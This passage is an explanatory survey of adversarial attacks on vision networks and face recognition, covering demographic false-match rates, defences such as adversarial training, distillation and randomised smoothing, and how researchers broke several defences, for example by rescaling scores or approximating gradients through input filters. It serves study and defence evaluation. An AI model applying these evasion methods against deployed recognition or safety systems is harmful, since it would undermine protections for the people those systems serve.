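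Searches have the same problem. One of the search algorithms in the talk returned a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

The number of false matches in a group also depends on who is in the gallery. In a simple example from Grother, a gallery contains 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is one in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is one in ten million. The example assumes that people match only others in their own group. If an operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the gallery, the first group gets about 200 false matches and the second about eight. The first group makes up a fifth of the gallery but gets 96% of the false matches.

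If the gallery held 40,000 people from the first group, its false matches would double to about 400. This supports part of the Georgetown argument from 2016, because a group that police arrest more often is likely to have more faces in a mugshot gallery. The calculation gives only the number of false matches, and the harm depends on what people do with them.

### From a false candidate to a wrong arrest

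Police investigators often set the threshold to zero. The system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however poor the matches are. If the person in the picture isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so the false positive rate is 100% by design, and it is the same for every group. Whether an innocent person becomes a suspect then depends on the people who review the list.

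Some systems return only candidates above a threshold, but the operator may be able to change it. In Grother's illustration of Clearview AI's version, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing. When the operator lowers the threshold to 42, the same evidence produces two possible suspects, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face recognition software wrongly matched each man's photograph to a picture of someone else. In both cases, people decided to treat the name the software returned as the culprit's. These two documented cases don't show how often this happens.

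Grother reports that very low resolution and turned heads can increase false matches as well as missed ones, so a poor picture may produce a confident wrong match instead of no match. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person came first but the scores were so weak that true and false matches were indistinguishable, and a human had to decide.

That decision is difficult because the search picked out the most similar faces from perhaps millions, so a stranger on the list may look very like the suspect. Grother considers current algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained, or when the faces come from a group they don't know well. People may still do better at ruling a candidate out, for example by noticing a small feature that appears in only one picture. They can also check other information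 about the case, such as where the candidate was at the time.

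## Defences and how they fared

In 2016 researchers had two main ways to protect a network against computed perturbations: training it on adversarial examples, and defensive distillation, which trains it on another network's probabilities instead of plain labels. Distillation had impressive test results, but Carlini and Wagner defeated it within a year of its publication. Adversarial training gave little protection against strong attacks at first, but it improved and became the most widely studied defence.

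### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within epsilon:

find the θ that minimises E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ is larger than ε

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. Suppose one set of weights gives a picture a loss of 0.1, but a perturbation within epsilon can raise it to 3.0. Another set gives the clean picture a loss of 0.3, and no such perturbation can raise it above 0.8. Ordinary training would select the first set and adversarial training the second, despite its slightly higher loss on the clean picture.

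Nobody can find the exact worst perturbation for a large network, so training relies on an attack to estimate it. In a November 2016 paper, Kurakin and colleagues used an attack that takes a single step towards the least likely label. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in batches of 32 images, and replaced half of each batch with adversarial versions computed against the current network. They picked epsilon at random for each image, because a network trained with one fixed epsilon became robust only to that value. The table gives top-1 accuracy on altered images with an epsilon of 8.

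| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Basic iterative | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The network almost completely resisted the kind of attack it had trained on, but the training gave it almost no extra protection against attacks that take many small steps. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network against one of them.

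A network can lower its loss on one-step examples either by becoming stable everywhere within epsilon of each image or by curving its loss surface close to the image, so that the gradient there points towards a harmless change. The second method is enough to defeat an attacker who computes the gradient once and takes a single step. An iterative attacker changes pixel values by one level, computes the gradient again and soon leaves the curved region.

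Kurakin's group found a second way for training to go wrong, which they called label leaking. A network trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method was more accurate on the altered images than on the clean ones. The method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to identify the label from it. The group therefore advised against testing defences with one-step attacks that use the correct label.

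One-step training still has this weakness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation sizes. At the smallest, a recent one-step method gave 22.68% robust accuracy and iterative training gave 23.78%. At the largest, the one-step method's robust accuracy fell to zero, while iterative training's was 4.13%.

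### A second network trained on softened answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for copying a large network into a smaller one. It depends on a number T, the temperature, which divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

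At the usual temperature of 1, the washing machine's scores of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature of 20 keeps them in the same order but brings them much closer together, at 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%.

The defender first trains a network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using these probabilities as labels. After training, the defender sets the temperature back to 1 and uses the second network.

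Papernot's group gave two reasons why this should help. First, training a network to label a badly written 7 as a 7 and nothing else pushes it towards extreme confidence, while a soft label of 60% for 7 and 40% for 1 also records that the digit looks like a 1. Second, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of the probabilities, which attackers use to find a perturbation.

The researchers tested the defence on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, a total of 900 attempts. Their attack made large changes to a few of the most influential pixel values in each image, up to a limit of 112 values.

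| Temperature in training | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients also shrank as predicted. At a temperature of 100, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

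### How distillation failed

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained where the tiny gradients came from. Papernot's group had assumed that the scores stay the same when they calculated the effect of temperature. But a network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to make its scores about 100 times larger, to make up for division by the temperature. In one test, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482.

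When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the network no longer scales down these huge scores. If the washing machine's scores become 500, 300 and 100, the probability of "dishwasher" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that such networks use can't hold a value that small, so the computer rounds it to zero, and usually the gradient too. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to follow. The boundary between the two labels may be as close as before, because multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which one is highest.

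Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes, the attack made a distilled network choose the intended wrong digit in 96.4% of cases, altering 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. These results show that distillation gave no protection. They don't show that it makes matters worse, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned their changes for distilled networks.

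Carlini and Wagner's better-known paper followed in August. Their new attack uses the raw scores, so the rounding in softmax doesn't affect it. The attack succeeded every time against distilled networks for digits and for CIFAR-10, whether they measured the change by L0, L2 or L∞. Distillation did make somewhat larger changes necessary. For a randomly chosen target on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still equivalent to changing every value by less than three levels.

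They also repeated the temperature experiment. The older attack's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot's group had found. With the new attack, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance needed to fool the network.

In a second attack, which didn't use the distilled network's gradient, Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. When they required the ordinary network to misclassify the examples with very high confidence, all of them fooled the distilled network too. The distilled network did need higher-confidence examples than an ordinary target, so distillation made the attack somewhat harder, but not nearly enough to stop it.

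Dividing the scores should have made the fast gradient sign method effective too, but distillation still resisted it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This hardly helps a defender, since an attacker can choose another method.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* classifies distillation as gradient masking, a defence that makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The survey adds that Papernot's group later extended the method to deal with its numerical instability.

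The first tests checked whether existing attacks failed, but a real attacker can read about the defence and adapt. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack fails, since the reason may be as superficial as a rounded number. They also proposed testing any new defence by attacking it directly with a strong method and by checking that high-confidence adversarial examples from an unprotected network don't transfer to it. In October, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group similarly computed new universal perturbations for each retrained network.

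### Stronger attacks during training

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) kept adversarial training but replaced the one-step attack with PGD, an iterative one. They argued that if training made the worst loss within epsilon of each input small, no attack within that limit could succeed, even one not yet invented.

That argument depends on PGD finding perturbations close to the worst case. To check, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs found many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find perturbations with much higher losses, though it can't rule out a rare one that every run missed.

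The CIFAR-10 network was trained with an epsilon of 8 and seven steps, so each weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. The table gives the resulting network's accuracy. The same design reaches 95.2% with ordinary training.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
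| PGD examples from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD examples from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

A white-box attacker could still make the network mislabel more than half of the images, and Mądry and colleagues called the result "far from satisfactory". The last row is more encouraging, because examples computed on an ordinary network hardly worked. An attacker using a substitute network would need one that had also been adversarially trained.

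Handwritten digits were much easier to protect. With an epsilon of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, a network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack tried, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Mądry's group also found that robust classification needs a larger network. Their smallest networks could learn to read digits with ordinary training, but gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. This may explain why Kurakin's team had earlier gained nothing from training on iterative examples for ImageNet. That team had suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

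### Cleaning, detection and hidden gradients

Other researchers tried to protect a network without changing how it was trained, by cleaning each image before it reached the network or by training a detector to reject altered images.

Cleaning the input often works in tests because it blocks the gradient, but the network itself remains as vulnerable as before. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, for example, 120 and 121 both become 128. A small change to the input therefore usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero.

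Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a simple way round such filters. The attacker runs the filter normally when computing the network's answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. Because a cleaned image looks much like the original, the resulting gradient is only slightly wrong, and over many steps it is good enough. If a defence instead transforms the picture at random each time, the attacker averages the gradient over many transformations, as for the printed turtle.

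They tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, and to 55% for the other. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of them also included.

The network by Mądry's group was one of the two defences that didn't hide gradients, and the group's claims about it held up. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of about 8. The other defence also used a form of adversarial training, and kept 15% with an epsilon of about 4.

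Athalye and colleagues list checks for whether a defence is hiding its gradients. An iterative attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who doesn't. If the attacker may change the image without limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. A defence that fails one of these checks has probably disrupted the attack without making the network harder to fool.

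Detectors have done no better against attackers who know about them. Such an attacker looks for a change that fools both the detector and the network, as with the generated eyeglass frames. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Carlini and Wagner's attack had got past ten detection methods. One of the defences that Athalye's group broke in 2018 was also a detection method, and its accuracy fell to 5%.

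### Guarantees that don't depend on an attack

Certified methods prove that no change within a given distance can alter the label of a particular image.

One approach limits how fast a network's scores can change. If moving an image by an L2 distance of 1 changes the gap between any two scores by at most 1, a picture whose top score leads by 2 keeps its label under any change smaller than 2. It is difficult to build an accurate network under such a limit. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certifiably robust vision transformer that was 7.48 percentage points more accurate under attack than an earlier certified design on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

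Another approach, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and gives the label that the network chooses most often. If the network gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above 50%, no change smaller than R can alter the system's answer:

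R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here R is an L2 distance and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is about 84% and 2 when p is about 97.7%.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network labels 9,800 of 10,000 noisy copies "washer". Allowing for sampling error, the true share is very likely at least 97.7%. R is then 0.25 × 2, or 0.5.

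The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, all the copies that the network gets wrong lie in the direction of the attacker's change. Even then, a change of 0.25 lowers the share of "washer" answers only to 84%, and a change of 0.5 lowers it to 50%, so "washer" still wins the vote for any change smaller than 0.5. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but it is statistical because the system tests only a sample of the possible noise.

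The certified distance is small for a large picture. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by a third of a level. An attacker who changes every value by 4 levels moves the image by about 6.1, or 12 times the certified distance. Certifying that distance with the same share of correct answers would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3, three times the whole pixel range, and no network could recognise anything through it. Each answer also takes thousands of runs of the network.

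### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still usually compare defences on RobustBench, a ranking that uses the four attacks of AutoAttack. To discourage designers from tuning their defences to these four, the paper *RobustBench* also invites attacks adapted to a particular model.

Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking is MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a very large network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists another network of the same size first, perhaps because the paper used an earlier version of the ranking. The table compares MeanSparse with older networks, all tested with an epsilon of 8. The figures for the 2021 network come from a partial copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website.

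| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| WideResNet-28-10 with extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | AutoAttack |
| PreActResNet-18 with 100 million synthetic images, 2021 | 87.35% | 58.50% | AutoAttack and one further attack |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

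Extra data made a large difference even without a large network. The 2021 network is small, but it matched the accuracy of Mądry's network on unaltered images and was almost 13 points more accurate under a tougher set of attacks. The top network is very large and also uses later training methods, so its lead doesn't show how much size alone contributed.

Even with this network, AutoAttack could change the answer for about a fifth of the pictures that the network had labelled correctly, in a task with only ten classes. All 98 networks that Bunzel examined in this part of the ranking date from 2024 or earlier, so the record has stood for some time.

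ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test on it with an epsilon of only 4. Bunzel found that 30 robust networks averaged 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack. Newer designs do much better than old ones. In the tests reported by *EasyRobust* (2025), the older VGG13 reached 49.14% on clean images and 23.08% under AutoAttack, while the best network, a Swin-B transformer, reached 75.05% on clean images.

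Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and found that accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison used ordinary networks trained with older methods even where versions trained with newer methods existed, so the real loss there may be larger. For a system that rarely faces an attacker, about eight more mistakes in every hundred pictures could easily outweigh the benefit.

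### Attacks outside the limit

Robust accuracy covers only the changes that the test allows. On digits, the accuracy of Mądry's network dropped sharply soon after the perturbation exceeded the epsilon used in training. ImageNet tests usually allow changes of up to 4 levels, but Kurakin's team had judged changes of 16 levels hard to notice, so the tests leave out many attacks that people would miss.

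How well a defence works also depends on how changes to an image are measured. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit network also resisted fairly large L2 changes, but Athalye's group warns that training only on L∞ examples gives limited protection under other measures. Stickers and eyeglass frames are an extreme case, because they change a small area by far more than an epsilon of 8 allows. The limit doesn't apply to a fooling image, because it has no original photograph to stay close to.

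A network can also resist every permitted change and still be wrong. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them might keep calling a husky in snow a wolf, whatever changes an attacker made within epsilon. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which studies ImageNet networks trained with an epsilon of 4, argues that robust networks don't necessarily categorise objects as people do.

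## What the failures mean for relying on a vision system

Researchers mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about what they imply. Some treat adversarial examples as a security hole. Others consider them laboratory results, because a real attacker has easier options. A third group is less concerned with attackers and takes the failures as evidence that networks don't recognise things as people do.

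### The case for a security hole

Many papers on defences start from the first view. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* quotes one that calls small perturbations "a major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks). NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), similarly calls evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, a "critical threat".

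The measurements support part of this. Attacks have worked on commercial models that describe pictures, on face recognition through a camera, and on the sign displays of two commercial cars. But they worked much less well in UC Irvine's larger test of consumer cars.

Some descriptions of the threat go beyond the evidence. Vassilev and colleagues say that well-known cases include people in glasses being misidentified "in high-security settings". In the eyeglass study they cite, three researchers stood in front of a camera in a room with no security measures.

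### Whether an attacker needs a small change

The researchers behind *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, who work at Google Brain and Princeton and include Goodfellow, looked for a real product where an attacker would need a change that nobody could see. They couldn't find a compelling one. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
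|---|---|
| A given picture with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given picture or video, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | A banned person in disguise passing a face recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a required message or content | An advertisement sent as an image to get past a spam filter |
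| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Most research on defences uses rules close to those in the first row, where the attacker gets a random picture and may change it by up to epsilon. More than fifty papers had used these rules by 2018. But people who stream a stolen boxing match can make larger changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Epsilon is also a poor measure of what people notice. A person would barely notice a whole picture shifted sideways by one pixel, but the change is usually large by any of the standard measures.

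The group also asked whether an attacker would choose to target the machine learning at all. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good prosthetic disguise would fool both the guard and the software, while patterned glasses might fool only the software. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could spray the number plate so that it overexposes photographs, and this would work even if a person reviewed them.

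These arguments are based on incentives rather than observations of criminals, and the researchers call their examples sketches. They also accept that a subtle attack can be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. That seems most relevant to road signs. Somebody would probably report a sign with a bag over it fairly soon, but might ignore a poster that looks like street art.

### What real attackers have done

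In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues draw on evidence about actual attacks to argue that attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

In a talk in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported searching the AI Incident Database and finding no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for thousands of pages (9,000 according to the talk, 4,600 according to NIST's later account). Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The team also collected 100 pages that had evaded the detector. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers had used simple methods such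 as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation.

This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, but the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-computed attack would make the detector classify a page as safe with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it.

The talk also explains why an attack on a model may fail against a complete system. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the system doesn't answer immediately. Papernot's substitute network needed a label for every input sent, so this design would make such an attack much harder.

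Counting queries also leaves out much of the time and effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the method that used more queries.

The slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients doesn't rule out other attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, which needs no gradient. The nearly blank images in *SPOOF* came from a search of this kind. At the end of their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues returned to whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

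In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. But that paper is about network intrusion and relies on Apruzzese's work, so it adds no new evidence about cameras.

### Recorded incidents

People have fooled vision systems outside research, but the documented cases are few and use cruder methods than a computed perturbation. The largest case that Vassilev and colleagues describe involved ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. This figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, because it covers only those the company noticed.

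Some attempts did succeed. According to US federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wearing wigs got fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The NIST guide classes this as an evasion attack, which is reasonable under a broad definition, but a network trained to resist small changes to pixels might not have stopped him.

The guide also lists attacks on commercial malware detectors and an email filter, but describes them as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to real attacks. None of the real incidents it lists involves an image with a computed perturbation.

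The lack of known cases may mean that such attacks are rare because simpler ones work, or that some have gone unrecognised. If a car misreads a subtly altered sign, the recorded picture looks normal and the error looks like any other. But a fraud investigator would probably notice patterned glasses in a stored photograph, so the lack of known cases is better evidence that this kind of identity fraud is rare than that attacks on cars are rare.

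### Evidence about how networks recognise things

On the third view, a perturbation is mainly a tool for finding out what a network has learned, so the view doesn't depend on whether any criminal ever uses one. Szegedy's group had no security purpose in 2013 and had simply found something surprising about networks. Ilyas and colleagues later attributed the finding to networks using patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice.

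*Motivating the Rules of the Game* reports a small experiment on the digit network by Mądry's group, which nobody had yet defeated within its epsilon limit. The researchers changed only background pixels, well away from the digit. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six queries. The network had learned to ignore small changes without learning that only the strokes of a digit matter.

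Failures that involve no attacker also fit this view, such as when a network failed to recognise a train pictured in an office, or a classifier called a husky a wolf because of the snow. But networks differ from people partly in degree. The perturbations that fool networks also slightly influence people's judgments, and the best models now do as well as people on many distorted pictures. A network can also be right more often than a person while using different cues.

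A tester's own sense of which pictures are difficult is a poor guide to which ones a vision system will get wrong. But knowing that a system may rely on odd cues isn't enough to work out its error rate, such as how often a car's sign reader will miss a sign.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Average test accuracy counts every mistake equally and assumes that nobody chooses the pictures in order to cause one.

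An attacker can exploit a vision system's errors without altering any pictures, by submitting ordinary ones until the system gets one wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* calls this a test set attack. If a system is 95% accurate, 60 random pictures give a 95% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, found many such errors, including one with a picture of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

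The paper argues that a defence which lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures should be assumed to make a system less secure, because it makes the test set attack easier. In a separate passage, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, writing that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The images produced by the fast gradient sign method are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but an attacker can generate them directly.

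He suggested choosing a model according to the conditions in which it will work, including how often attackers appear. The CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group can illustrate this. Ordinary training gives 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training gives 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Suppose that attackers supply a share q of the images and always fool the ordinary network. The two networks make equally many mistakes when

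7.9 × (1 − q) = 45.8 × q

which gives a q of about 15%. If attackers supply fewer images than that, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. But if a mistake caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an accidental one, the break-even share falls to about 1.7%. The choice therefore depends on two numbers that no accuracy test supplies.

### A phone unlocked by a face

Whether a vision system is reliable enough for a particular use depends partly on who can alter the input, how many attempts they get, what harm a wrong answer would do, and what other checks exist.

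A thief with a stolen phone controls everything in front of the camera and doesn't have to hide anything from a bystander. It therefore doesn't matter whether a person would notice the changes, or how accurate the system is against small changes to an image (its robust accuracy at a small epsilon). The attack is still difficult because the thief has to impersonate one particular person, through a sensor that may measure depth as well as brightness, and normally can't feed the phone a digital file.

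A vision system is much easier to fool if it allows many attempts. Suppose a mask of the owner unlocks a phone one time in ten. If attempts are independent, a thief has a 41% chance of unlocking it within five attempts and a 99.5% chance within fifty. A limit on attempts is simple to build and doesn't require a better network. It is less effective against a thief who first practises on another phone of the same model, using a mask of a willing helper.

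If the phone accepts the wrong person, a thief may get into the owner's messages and bank accounts, whereas if it rejects the owner, the owner just types a passcode. The manufacturer can therefore set a strict acceptance threshold with little inconvenience to owners. But the passcode doesn't help once the phone has accepted a false face, so the manufacturer still needs a liveness check that works against masks and screens.

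The most useful test would therefore measure how often the best available mask or virtual head unlocks that model of phone within the permitted number of attempts. It should report results for individual people, since the success rate of impersonating someone with eyeglass frames ranged from 0% to 100% depending on who was impersonating whom. The test should also use the software that actually runs on the phone. Manufacturers often store a network's weights at lower precision to save memory, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can make the network less robust.

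### A car that reads signs

Anyone who can reach the roadside can alter a road sign, and so can wind, dirt or a falling branch. People can also put images of signs in front of a vision system without meaning to. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* mentions pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them.

An attacker who alters a road sign once gets a new chance with every passing car that relies on a vision system, and does not need to be there. If the sign makes only one such car in 1,000 behave wrongly, and 5,000 pass each day, then five will behave wrongly each day until someone replaces the sign. Harming a particular driver is much harder, because that driver's car may pass only once and takes many pictures as it approaches.

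A phone can refuse to unlock with little harm, but a car has no equally safe option. It may cause a collision at the junction if it ignores a real stop sign, or be hit from behind if it brakes for a false one. Raising the threshold for detecting signs makes false braking less likely but missed signs more likely.

Checks outside the network matter more than its accuracy on single pictures. A car may have a map, a record of signs it has already detected, other sensors or an attentive driver. Designers have to plan for missed signs even when nobody is attacking the system, and the same measures protect against some attacks.

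Extra checks help less when they fail together. If the camera misses one sign in 100 and the map lacks one in 100, both will miss the same sign only once in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. But a temporary sign at roadworks may be missing from every map, and then the car depends on the camera alone. Adding another kind of sensor may not help either. Vassilev and colleagues report that models which combine several kinds of input are not necessarily more robust, and that researchers have built attacks on several inputs at once.

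A test for a car should measure what the car does when a sign is altered, damaged, missing or false. Several of the road-sign tests recorded only a label or a symbol on a display.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The developer must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system should also be resilient to errors and faults, so the article covers accidental failures as well as attacks.

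The fifth paragraph, as reproduced by the data protection company DATUREX, names adversarial examples. Developers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use them, and these must suit the circumstances and the risks.

The article doesn't set an epsilon, a minimum robust accuracy or a list of attacks to test, so the developer must decide what is appropriate and justify it. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the technical standards and measurement methods that would make them more precise. Without such standards, two developers could test similar systems against very different attacks and both claim to comply.

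The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for standalone systems and from August 2027 for systems built into regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the date on which it took effect as 27 July. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
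|---|---|
| Standalone systems in listed areas, such as law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The first date comes from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the second from Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus*. Whether Article 15 covers a phone or car that contains a vision network depends on how the Act classifies the system.

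According to Orrick, a standalone system already on the EU market before December 2027 has to meet the duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, although separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. A private operator could therefore keep using an unmodified face recognition system that nobody had tested against adversarial examples.

### What NIST advises

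NIST's voluntary guide provides a common vocabulary for attacks, sorted by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and describes the defences available for each. It lists three kinds of defence as promising against evasion attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that certain changes can't alter a network's answer. It also describes their drawbacks, which include lower accuracy for the first two and heavy computation for the third.

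The most practical advice from Vassilev and colleagues is that researchers should attack their own defences, as Carlini and Wagner also advised in 2016. They also want accuracy, robustness and other qualities measured together, because an improvement in one may hide a loss in another.

The guide doesn't cover ordinary inaccuracy, so a developer who followed it closely could still sell a car that misses signs in the rain. It also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, on the grounds that this depends on the use. A phone maker still has to decide how many successes in 1,000 attempts with a mask are too many, and a car maker has to decide the same about missed stop signs.
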